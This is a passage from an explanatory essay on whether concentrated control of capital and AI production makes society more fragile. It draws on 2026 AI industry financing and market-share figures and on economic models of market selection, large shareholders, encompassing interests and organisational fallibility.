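# Does concentrated control of capital and AI make society more fragile?

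## What is concentrated in AI, and what fragility, accountability and entrenchment mean

Control is concentrated when a few people or organisations make the decisions about a large share of capital or AI production, regardless of who owns it. AI production is the making and running of advanced AI, including the chips, data centres, models, staff and money involved. Writers disagree about whether such concentration makes a society sturdier or more fragile, and much of the disagreement is about what happens after someone makes a very large mistake.

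In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, said it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services to train and run its models, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT. By May its revenue was running at $47 billion a year (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*), so the commitment equalled more than two years of revenue at that rate. Nothing so far suggests that the decision was wrong, but it could prove wrong if demand for AI levelled off or a cheaper method left the data centres idle.

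The harm would start with Anthropic's shareholders and staff, and with Amazon, which would own buildings full of chips that nobody wanted to rent. It might also spread to households. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that public guarantees, pension money, tax concessions and regulated utility investments can shift the losses of a private boom to households while a few owners keep the gains. A board, quite possibly the same one, would then decide on the next commitment of this size. The people who suffer from the error, the people who pay for it and the people who decide next time can therefore be three different groups.

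### Ownership, control and market share

"Concentration" can refer to ownership of wealth, control over decisions, or a company's share of a market, and each can occur without the others. Suppose one family owns 90% of the shares in a company that sells AI models, but those shares carry no votes, an independent board runs the business, and its models make up 3% of the market's sales. Only wealth is concentrated in this case. If millions of savers instead owned the company through their pension funds, while the founder kept a small block of shares with most of the votes, control would be concentrated in one person, who would bear little of any loss. The gap between a person's share of the votes and their share of the profits and losses is called the control wedge. If the savers had their votes back and the company won 90% of sales, most users of AI would depend on one supplier, even though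 no owner was especially rich and the shareholders could sack the board.

In real companies, ownership and formal control can be held by different parties. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, seven partners, including Google and the chip designer Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock. That stock carries a good deal of ownership but no formal control. According to *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (Cousins, 2026), a trust whose members are supposed to represent the public interest can appoint and dismiss directors.

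The distinction matters because critics of concentration often worry about different things, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. The economist Gabriel Zucman, whom Cousins quotes, sees a tension between extreme wealth and a working democracy. Marciniak is more concerned with dependence. When customers can't easily replace a provider, the terms it sets for research, data and access work rather like public rules, which he calls private governance. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to create a $7 trillion public fund. That would transfer a great deal of wealth, but whether it transferred any control would depend on the stock's voting rights and who exercised them. Breaking a dominant company in two would cut its market share but could leave the same founder in charge of both halves.

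### Fragility, accountability and entrenchment

A system is fragile if harm grows faster than the size of the error or shock that causes it. A bank with $8 of its own money behind every $100 of loans can lose $4 and keep operating. A loss of $12, three times as large, leaves it unable to repay its depositors and also harms people who never dealt with the bank.

A simple calculation shows why concentration might matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a loss of x billion dollars does x² units of harm to society. Ten developers each stake $10 billion on a different idea, and each idea has an independent one in ten chance of failing completely. The expected loss is $10 billion, the same as if a single developer staked $100 billion on one idea at the same odds. But the expected harm is 190 units for the ten separate bets and 1,000 for the single one. If harm were proportional to losses, the expected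 harm would be the same in both cases.

This result might not hold for two reasons. First, the single developer might be better at choosing. If its failure rate is below 1.9% instead of 10%, the concentrated bet is less harmful. Second, the ten developers might all back the same idea for the same reason and fail together. This correlated error brings the harm back to 1,000, however many companies there are.

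Accountability means that decision-makers must explain themselves, bear losses from their errors, and can lose their position. If the chief executive of a listed company pays far too much for a rival, the company has to report the loss in its accounts, the executive's own shares fall in value, and the board may replace the executive. Some decision-makers face only part of this. A founder who gambles a private fortune loses their own money, but nobody can demand an explanation or remove them, while a hired manager may lose the job and still keep the bonuses from the good years.

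A stock market listing mostly requires a company to explain more about itself. According to Cousins, it has to produce audited-style reporting, risk analyses and forecasts, and disclose lawsuits over copyright or safety. Deutsche Bank's researchers, whom he cites, expect this to clarify business models that have so far been opaque. Whether a listing also makes the people in charge easier to remove depends on voting rights and trusts.

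Entrenchment means that holders of wealth or control can keep it even when they decide badly. The owner of the only bridge in a valley is entrenched because he can let the road surface rot and still collect the toll, whereas a baker who sells stale bread loses customers to the baker across the street. A long lead isn't enough to show entrenchment, since a baker may lead for thirty years by being the best in town. Marciniak describes a loop in AI that could fit either case: computing power allows better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. A company that benefits from this loop is entrenched if the loop would continue through a run of poor models.

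### Limited liability

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose shareholders put $10 billion into a company, the company borrows another $20 billion, and it spends all $30 billion on data centres that end up worth $12 billion. The lenders take the $12 billion and lose $8 billion. The shareholders lose their $10 billion, but they don't have to sell their houses or use their other savings to cover the lenders' loss. In general, if a company ends up worth V and owes D, its shareholders are left with V − D or zero, whichever is larger.

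That floor changes which gambles attract shareholders. Suppose the company can choose between a safe plan, which will leave it worth $32 billion, and a bold plan with a 40% chance of $60 billion and a 60% chance of $4 billion. The bold plan is worth less on average, at $26.4 billion, but it is better for the shareholders. After the $20 billion debt, they expect $16 billion from the bold plan and $12 billion from the safe one, because the lenders bear most of the loss if the bold plan fails. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

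Lenders know this, and they can charge more interest or write conditions into the loan. They have less reason to do so if they think the company is too big to fail, meaning they expect a government to rescue it because its collapse would do so much damage. A stranger whom the company injures had no chance to negotiate terms. The company is liable with everything it owns, but if the claim exceeds that, the victim generally can't collect the rest from the shareholders. The exceptions are mostly for fraud and sham companies, and executives remain liable for their own wrongdoing.

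The case for the rule is still strong. Without it, a teachers' pension fund could hardly risk buying a single share in a company it didn't supervise, and projects that need tens of billions of dollars from strangers would struggle to raise the money.

### Who holds what at the end of 2026

The AI supply chain is most concentrated in chip manufacturing and the equipment it requires. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, including designs from competing companies. Chip design is more competitive. Nvidia dominates sales to outside buyers, helped by the software that surrounds its processors, but AMD, Huawei, Amazon and Google also have their own AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025,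 mainly because of its in-house chips.

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The count misses some owners and is now a year old. It also measures ownership, not use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total in May at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. It tentatively estimated that frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, were using less than half of that. Anthropic and OpenAI may increase their share of use quickly over the next few years.

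Three companies held 61% of the market for rented computing, or cloud services, in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. No other company had more than 4%. The three companies' combined share had barely changed from 62% a year earlier, though Google had gained three points and Amazon had lost three. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It is roughly 1,350 for this market and would be 10,000 for a pure monopoly. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

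These companies compete in a market that grew 55% in a year, to $168 billion a quarter. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in 2026, entered Synergy's top ten with a 3% share, and Anthropic entered with 2%. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Keeping up is expensive. Fortune reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would spend $220 billion this year and still be short of capacity.

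Frontier models look like the most contested layer, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all competing. Cousins notes that openly available Chinese models promise similar performance for a fraction of the price. Revenue has also shifted quickly between rivals. Oreskovic reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

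But these rivals depend on the same suppliers, and sometimes on each other. Cousins reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing. That is about a third of Anthropic's average monthly revenue over those nine months. Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. Marciniak's warning that a variety of products can coexist with concentrated infrastructure seems to fit this layer.

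Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map such ties in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used a language model to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They argue that a local shock can spread through the whole system where a few organisations control the flow of something everyone needs. They also look for loops, in which one company invests in another and the money eventually returns to the first. A loop may be a sign of a healthy industry or a way of inflating valuations, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the large model developers, so it isn't enough to determine how exposed the system is.

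The last layer is investment, where a handful of companies took in very large sums in 2026. Developers without a search engine or an online shop to fund them need outside capital, and this year they turned to the stock market. SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It raised $75 billion at first, rising to $85.7 billion after the banks running the sale took up extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Some of that money will go to rockets rather than AI. The listing also made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire.

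Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May, at a valuation of $965 billion. It filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June and sold shares in November, raising $81.3 billion on top of the $26 billion from its partners. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

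OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had more trouble raising money in the autumn. Investors had committed $122 billion to it in March, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), and it too filed confidentially for a listing. In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but demand fell short. By December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, had secured about $11 billion, and had postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026).

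In total, three companies received or secured promises of roughly $390 billion in a single year. That is a remarkable concentration of capital, though OpenAI's trouble suggests that investors are still willing to refuse a market leader.

### Four positions and five questions

Defenders of concentrated capital argue that markets move money towards people who judge well and away from those who judge badly (market selection), and that owners with a lot at stake have strong reasons to decide carefully. Critics answer that when a few people decide for everyone, one error causes a large loss that everyone shares. Others worry mainly about entrenchment, the risk that AI will make its owners so rich and powerful that nobody can remove them, however badly they decide. Some people who work on AI safety think a few developers are safer than many, because a small group can agree to be cautious and a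 government can monitor it.

A person can hold more than one of these views at once. It is perfectly coherent to think that a few developers are safer than many and also that they would become impossible to remove. Much of the disagreement turns on five questions of fact:

- Have concentrated systems failed more often than dispersed ones, or more severely?
- If a very large bet on AI failed, would the investors and executives behind it bear the losses?
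- Would AI developers pay for the harm they caused to outsiders, who never agreed to the risk?
- Can anyone remove the people who control AI companies after bad decisions?
- Do leading positions in AI last, or do rivals catch up?

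## The case that concentrated capital rewards and enforces good decisions

Defenders of concentrated capital argue that if market selection works, anyone who ends up with a great deal of money has probably judged well. They add that a large owner has more reason than a small one to stop a company wasting money, and that someone who owns much of an economy loses money when it does badly.

### How markets select

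In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that under competition, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there. He compared firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might take them for good planners. Nobody has to identify the good decisions in advance, and a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals to survive.

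Other economists applied the idea to investors. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, and that their forecasts would then carry more weight in market prices (as recounted in *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley 2007). On this view, some concentration of wealth is useful because it gives the best forecasters the most say over which companies get money.

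*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proved a precise version of this. In its model, investors bet on a series of yes-or-no events and use a formula called the Kelly rule to decide how much of their wealth to stake. Staking everything on a favourable bet would maximise expected profit, but a single loss would wipe the investor out. The Kelly rule picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets.

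Suppose a ticket costs m dollars and pays $1 if an event happens. An investor who thinks the event has a probability p higher than m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on it. An investor whose p is lower than m stakes a fraction (m − p)/m of her wealth against it. The price settles where the two sides balance, which is at the average of all the investors' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

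Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening each time. Ada believes the chance is 60%, Ben believes it is 50%, and they start with $100 each. The ticket costs 55 cents. Ada stakes $11.11 on the event and Ben stakes $9.09 against it. If it happens, Ada has $109.09 and Ben has $90.91. If it doesn't, Ada has $88.89 and Ben has $111.11. The ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's is therefore multiplied by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) when the event happens and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) when it doesn't.

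Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the same numbers. A statistician who initially thinks Ada and Ben are equally likely to be right, and then sees the event happen, should raise her probability for Ada to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or 54.5%, which is also Ada's new share of the total wealth. The match holds after every bet and for any number of investors, so each investor's share of the wealth measures how well the evidence so far supports their beliefs.

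In 100 bets the event typically happens 60 times. The ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's is then 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, which gives Ada 88% of the money. The ticket price has risen to 58.8 cents, close to its true value of 60, although neither has changed their mind.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the market do badly. Each forecast receives a penalty of ln(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The market's total penalty can exceed the best investor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that investor's starting share of the wealth. Ada started with half, so the market's total penalty can exceed hers by at most 0.69, however many bets there are.

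That is an impressive result for a process nobody runs. But 100 bets is a lot, and Ben can get lucky and be ahead if the event happens 55 times or fewer.

| Number of bets | Ada's typical share of the wealth | Chance that Ben is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 37% |
| 100 | 88% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A fund that makes hundreds of small investments is in the lower half of this table, where the market can tell good funds from bad ones fairly well. The largest decisions in AI are much rarer. A company might make ten commitments in a decade on the scale of Anthropic's $100 billion deal with Amazon, and after ten bets the worse judge is still ahead more than a third of the time. If several of those commitments depend on the same forecast of demand for AI, they will succeed or fail together, and the ten may amount to only two or three separate bets.

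A wider gap in judgement shows up sooner. If the event had an 80% chance and Ada knew it, while Ben still believed it was 50%, Ben would be ahead after ten bets only 12% of the time. So a decade of market results is probably enough to identify a terrible judge of very large bets, but not to reliably distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

A small starting share also slows the process. If Ada had begun with $1 for every $999 of Ben's, she would typically need about 340 bets to draw level. A newcomer with better judgement than a dominant investor could be in this position.

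### When selection fails

The betting model's assumptions favour the argument, because every bet pays out promptly, everyone reinvests all their winnings, and no investor considers their own effect on the price. The last assumption is a problem for a defence of concentration, since someone with 88% of the money would move the price and might learn to exploit that.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied an economy in which people also spend some of their wealth. They first assumed complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event. In such markets, only the accuracy of people's beliefs and their patience determine who keeps any wealth in the long run, and their appetite for risk makes no difference.

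Patience can therefore make up for poor judgement. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a survival index for cases where the odds stay the same from one period to the next. The index is the logarithm of a person's discount factor (how much they value next period relative to this one) minus a measure of how far their beliefs are from the truth. In their simplest example, the discount factor is also the share of wealth that the person reinvests each period. Ben's beliefs lower his index by 0.020, while Ada's don't lower hers. If Ada reinvests 95% of her wealth and Ben reinvests 98%, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Ben's index is higher, so he eventually owns almost everything, and the market price settles at his mistaken estimate of 50%.

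Selection also can't produce a belief that nobody holds. If all investors are equally patient and all are wrong about AI, wealth flows to whoever is least wrong, and prices stay wrong. Blume and Easley conclude that selection alone can't make a market better informed than its fittest trader.

In incomplete markets the result can break down altogether. Blume and Easley describe how over-optimists can win. The optimists' enthusiasm pushes up the price of an asset, and better-informed investors sensibly buy less of it and spend more of their money now. The optimists save more, so they eventually own the economy. The example doesn't show how often this happens. Blume and Easley wrote in 2007 that the connection between market structure and selection was "not well-understood".

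Real markets are incomplete. Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, a sceptic had no public shares in the company to bet against, and OpenAI still has none. A sceptic could bet against chip designers or cloud providers instead, but those companies might do well even if a particular developer failed.

Selection among firms also has problems. Blume and Easley report a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise expected profit eventually go bankrupt, because they pay their owners so much that a long enough run of losses exhausts what they kept. Blume and Easley also cite Stephen Enke, who argued in 1951 that competition would leave only firms that were close to the best possible. Enke limited this claim to firms in active competition and excluded isolated monopolies. His argument would therefore stop applying if selection left only one firm, because that firm would have no competitors.

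### Why a large shareholder pays attention

The second argument is that large shareholders have more reason to stop bad decisions. Suppose a company's managers are about to waste $500 million on an acquisition, and stopping them would cost a shareholder $20 million in research, lawyers and campaigning. A shareholder with 1% of the company would save only $5 million, so she would lose money by acting. If a hundred people own 1% each, all of them may wait for somebody else to act, and the company loses the $500 million. A shareholder with 10% would save $50 million, which is well above the cost. In general, intervening pays when the shareholder's stake multiplied by the company's gain is more than the cost, which in this case means owning more than 4%.

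In *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (1986), Shleifer and Vishny modelled this free-rider problem and found that a large minority shareholder partly solves it. A 10% owner still ignores the 90% of the benefit that goes to others. She wouldn't spend $60 million to save the company $500 million, because her share of the saving would be only $50 million, although the shareholders as a group would want her to.

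In *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders, Edmans and Holderness (2017) compare a company to a house. An owner who decides whether to replace the roof also bears the cost of a leak, while a roofer she hires may be tempted to use cheap materials. Edmans and Holderness doubt that a company would survive for long if all its shareholders were passive and held tiny stakes. Such companies are rare, and one study found that 96% of listed American firms had at least one shareholder with a stake of 5% or more.

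The evidence that large shareholders improve companies is decent but mixed. Barclay and Holderness found that when a large block of shares changed hands, the company's market value rose by 16%. The block was the same size before and after, so the rise suggests that investors cared about who owned it. When activist hedge funds acquire 5% of a company, its share price tends to go up and stay up. But Edmans and Holderness found no consistent relationship between the size of the largest block and the company's value. Some studies found no relationship, and others found that value rose with block size up to a point and then fell. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because large investors choose which companies to buy into.

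Large shareholders can also use their influence to benefit themselves, for example by steering contracts to another business they own. One study in the survey estimated that each $1 an owner extracted this way reduced the firm's value by $1.76. It also found that trades of large blocks of shares raised firm value by 19%, so supervision by large shareholders probably added more value than the abuse destroyed. Owners with most of their fortune in one company may also be too cautious, and the firms they control tend to have steadier returns. Someone who worries about reckless bets on AI might see that caution as an advantage.

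The argument is weaker for the very largest companies. Edmans and Holderness point out that if good supervision raises a company's value by a certain percentage, a shareholder's incentive to supervise depends on the dollar value of their stake. Anthropic listed at a valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion. An investor with 0.1% of it would have nearly $1.5 billion at stake and would gain about $15 million from a change that made the company 1% more valuable. That could give hundreds of owners a reason to supervise a company of this size, though they might not have enough votes to change anything. The argument also assumes that whoever controls the votes bears a matching share of the losses, which isn't true when a founder has extra votes or a company expects a rescue.

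### Owners with a stake in the whole economy

A shareholder who supervises a company well may just help it profit at other people's expense. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson considers owners whose interests are broad enough to include those other people. Olson, himself a democrat, saw some truth in the reasoning of a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because a king owns the country and will repair it as a householder repairs faulty wiring.

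In China in the 1920s, most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to roving bandits, even though he taxed them heavily. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to keep working. He also gains by spending some of the money on keeping order and on anything else that makes his subjects more productive.

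Olson called a large stake in a country's total income an encompassing interest. In his account, a ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income will keep spending on public works until the last dollar adds only $3 to that income, because his share is then $1. He also stops raising taxes when the last dollar he collects costs the country $3, because he bears a third of that loss. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income has far less reason to hold back, since it gains from any favour that costs the country less than $100 for every $1 it receives. A defender of concentrated capital can conclude that a few owners with broad interests would do less damage than many with narrow ones.

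But by this measure, today's AI owners look more like the lobby than the king. In the first nine months of 2026, even Anthropic's revenue was well under 1% of American output. The argument would fit AI owners better if AI produced a large share of national income. A pension fund that holds a small stake in nearly every listed company already has a fairly broad interest, and its members don't have to be rich.

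Olson also thought that a majority of citizens would treat the economy better than a king. Suppose either would collect a third of national income in taxes, but the majority also earns another third through work and investment. If collecting one more dollar of tax shrinks national income by $3, the king loses $1 of existing revenue and breaks even. The majority also loses $1 of its own earnings, so it would stop raising taxes sooner. McGuire and Olson (*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, 1996) proved that a majority with market earnings always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does. If it earns a large enough share of market income, it redistributes nothing. Broad interests may therefore be a better argument for spreading ownership widely than for concentrating it.

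The ruler's good behaviour also depends on how long he expects to stay. Suppose a factory is worth $100 million and pays $8 million a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last 20 years gains more by leaving it alone and collecting $160 million, while one who expects to last three years gains more by seizing it. Olson concluded that a ruler with no reason to care about the future turns back into a roving bandit. He thought this gave subjects good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". Company leaders can have short horizons too, and if they believe the next two years will decide who wins in AI, they may give little weight to damage that appears later.

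Olson's argument is hard to reconcile with market selection. Selection works only if people who judge badly lose their positions, preferably soon, but a broad owner needs to be confident of keeping their position for a long time to behave well. A society could try to get both benefits by letting owners lose their positions only through their own mistakes, but it is often hard to tell whether a loss came from a mistake or bad luck.

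### Profit as a reward for innovation

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that economists worried too much about whether a market had many sellers at a given moment. He thought the arrival of new products and methods that could destroy established firms, a process he called creative destruction, mattered more. The hope of profits that are large, at least for a while, persuades people to pay for the attempts.

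Suppose a new way of training AI models costs $1 billion to develop and has a one in five chance of working. An investor needs to expect more than $5 billion in profit from a success to cover the failures. If rivals could copy the method immediately, competition would push prices down to the cost of running the models and nobody would recover the $1 billion, so some temporary market power is part of the reward. Large firms may also be better placed to take such risks, because they can pay for five attempts and cover the total cost with the profit from any that succeed.

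This is a strong argument for letting successful innovators become rich. It is less clear that they should stay dominant, because a firm with a monopoly stands to lose profits from the next invention. Schumpeter answered that new rivals would eventually displace it anyway. His case for large profits therefore depends heavily on how long firms stay dominant.

### Luck, slow verdicts and unfamiliar decisions

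The simplest objection to this case is that wealth can become concentrated without anyone having good judgement. Suppose 1,024 equally skilled investors start with $1 million each, and every year each has an even chance of gaining 50% or losing 30%. After ten years, on average one of them will have gained every year and turned $1 million into nearly $58 million. Another ten will have gained in nine of the years and will hold about $27 million each. These 11 people, roughly 1% of the group, will own 12% of the money.

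*Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth* (Fargione, Lehman and Polasky, 2011) showed that chance alone can concentrate wealth without limit. In its model, everyone has equal talent and starting capital, reinvests everything, and draws a new random return each year. The share of wealth owned by the richest fraction of people, however small that fraction, eventually approaches 100%. The speed depends on how much returns vary between people, not on the average return, so wealth concentrates even in a shrinking economy. With high variation, the top 1%'s share rose from 40% to 90% in about a century. Splitting estates between heirs hardly slowed this, but a tax on the largest inherited fortunes stopped it.

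*A Simple Mechanism Causing Wealth Concentration* describes another model with a similar result. Each person's expected share of total wealth stays the same after every round of trading, yet wealth became concentrated among a few people from every starting distribution the researchers tried.

These models assume equal skill from the start, so they can't show that actual fortunes come from luck. Fargione and colleagues found that their model fitted the distribution of American wealth in 1995 better than the main alternative, but a model that included some skill might fit just as well. The models do show that a large fortune is weak evidence of good judgement unless we also know how many people tried and how many separate bets they made. Alchian made this point in 1950 with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight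 hours a day, each pair stopping when its two players are level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than the careful, and AI is a very uncertain business.

Fargione and colleagues also found that when luck leaves a few people owning most of the capital, the economy's most likely growth rate falls, because growth then depends on how those few happen to do. When many people run independent businesses, good and bad years roughly cancel out, and the most likely rate is close to the average return on everyone's capital.

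A second objection is that the market may take a long time to show whether investments in AI were good. Alchian's test was realised profit, but much of the wealth AI has created so far is in shares whose prices depend on future profits. An early investor can become rich because a later one pays more, long before anyone knows whether the data centres were a good idea. Private funding can lengthen the delay, since a private company has no daily share price and may go many months between funding rounds. A company with a large profitable business elsewhere can wait even longer. Blume and Easley explain that losses can force a firm out when it uses up its retained earnings or when investors refuse to give it more money. Google could fund years of disappointing AI research from its advertising revenue without either happening.

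The delay is limited, however, because a company that depends on outside money has to persuade investors again every time it runs short. Investors' reluctance to give OpenAI more money in the autumn looks like market selection, though they were judging price and prospects, and they might turn out to be wrong.

Finally, someone who earned a fortune through skill may then have to make decisions of a different kind. The betting example shows how slowly wealth adjusts. Suppose Ada has 88% of the money after 100 bets, and then the chance of the event changes to 50%. Ben is now the better judge, but he would typically need about 100 more bets to draw level, or nearly 1,000 if Ada had built up her lead over 1,000 bets. A better past record therefore means that the market keeps following Ada for longer after she has stopped being right.

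Investors can shorten this memory by betting less. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 investors who each staked a fifth of what the Kelly rule recommends. Wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the weight of an outcome in the market price fell by about half every 17 bets, so recent outcomes counted more than old ones. The price was also noisier. That noise is only a drawback in a stable world, but it could be worth accepting in one that keeps changing.

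Some of a founder's skills plausibly carry over to new kinds of decisions, such as hiring good people and admitting mistakes early, and a founder would presumably notice at some point that the world had changed. But a founder who has correctly predicted demand for search engines or chatbots has a record only on questions like those. Deciding whether a new AI model is safe enough to release is a different question, and few people have done it often enough for anyone to know whether they are good at it.

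## The case that concentrated decisions turn errors into large shared losses

Critics of concentration can grant that the people in charge of AI are unusually capable, since even capable people make mistakes. They argue that if one person decides for everyone, everyone suffers from that person's mistakes, whereas the mistakes of many separate decision-makers partly cancel out. The mistakes cancel less when people make the same ones at the same time, and companies with different owners may do that more often than one would expect.

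### What different arrangements get wrong

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people with imperfect judgement. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a junior manager and then a senior manager approve it. In a polyarchy, either manager can approve it alone.

Suppose two managers each approve 80% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. In a hierarchy, where both must approve a project, 64% of good projects and 1% of bad ones go ahead. In a polyarchy, where either can approve it, 96% of good projects and 19% of bad ones do. If good and bad projects are equally common, the polyarchy does better when a bad project loses as much as a good one earns, but the hierarchy does better when a bad project loses more than about 1.8 times as much. For a decision that could badly hurt outsiders, such as releasing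 a dangerous AI model, an extra veto may be worth the good projects it blocks.

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, describes an economy with very few venture capitalists as more hierarchical than one with many, because a new idea has fewer chances to find a backer. The difference is largest for unfamiliar ideas. If each investor has a 20% chance of recognising a strange but good idea, a single investor funds 20% of them, while ten independent investors together fund 89%. The ten also fund more bad ideas. If each has a 5% chance of backing a strange and bad idea, together they fund 40% of those.

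Sah gives the example of the photocopier. When the technology became feasible, almost every major office equipment company failed to see an attractive market for it, and Xerox was the exception. If one company had controlled the industry, it would probably have been one that missed the market.

The 40% figure is probably too high in practice, because people adjust to the system they are in. Sah points out that an investor in a polyarchy has reason to be stricter, because nobody will check her approval and some projects reach her because other investors have already turned them down.

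### One large bet or ten small ones

The number of decision-makers also affects how much results vary. Sah imagines a society that divides its wealth equally among investment managers who act independently. With fewer managers, the average result is the same but the swings are larger, because each manager's ability affects more of the total.

In the simplest version, each decision-maker has a 20% chance of losing all the capital they control. The expected loss is 20% of the total whether one person controls everything or ten people control equal parts. The variance of the loss is

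p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

where p is the chance of a loss, N is the number of decision-makers and r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that they err independently, and 1 means that they always err together. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average.

| Who controls the capital | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing everything |
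|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 40 points | 20% |
| Ten people, independent errors | 20% | 13 points | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten people, correlation of 0.5 | 20% | 30 points | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is correct if all ten copy the same judgement half the time and decide independently the rest of the time. Other patterns with the same correlation would give a different chance of total loss.

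Adding more people hardly helps once their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation never falls below 28 points, however many people there are. N decision-makers whose errors have a correlation of r produce the same spread as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. The ten people in the last row are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent decision-makers, and at that correlation no group would be equivalent to more than two.

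As with the ten developers who each staked $10 billion, the spread of losses matters only if large losses do disproportionate harm. If harm is again the square of the loss, measured in percentage points, the expected harm is the square of the average loss plus the variance. That is 2,000 units for one person, 560 for ten independent people and 1,280 for ten people whose errors are correlated.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, bases his account of fragility on this kind of curve. In *Antifragile* (2012), he calls something fragile if one large shock hurts it more than many small shocks of the same total size, as a boulder does more damage than its weight in pebbles. Such a thing is worse off when results vary more, even if the average stays the same.

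According to Sah, a society might have such a curve because its later performance may drop sharply if its capital falls below some threshold. For example, when a country's credit rating collapses, it shelves half-finished projects, pays more to borrow for years and may suffer lasting damage to its banks and industry. A single bad dictator can push a country below the threshold in a few years, leaving good successors with less to work with. A failed AI investment could also push a society below it by bringing down lenders, as in a banking crisis. But if the failure mostly reduced the wealth of rich shareholders, there might be no threshold to cross, and the critics' case would be much weaker.

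A larger group of decision-makers is more likely to include someone with the abilities that turn out to matter, even if a society with only a few important posts can take more care over filling them. Sah accepts that choosing on merit is better than bribery and nepotism, and notes that China ran a bureaucracy on this principle for more than two millennia. But candidates learn to pass the test, and the abilities a society needs tend to change faster than its methods of selection.

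Mistakes in choosing people can also compound. When a few managers appoint most of the successors, their own quality, good or bad, spreads through the organisation, so the possible results vary more widely. If each additional good manager adds less than the last, this variation also lowers the organisation's average output. The same plausibly applies to a founder who chooses the next generation of executives.

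As evidence, Sah observes that South Korea and Singapore did very well under centralised rule, while most other centralised developing countries did badly. His argument predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove much, since poverty may also make dictatorship more likely.

### Firms too large to average out

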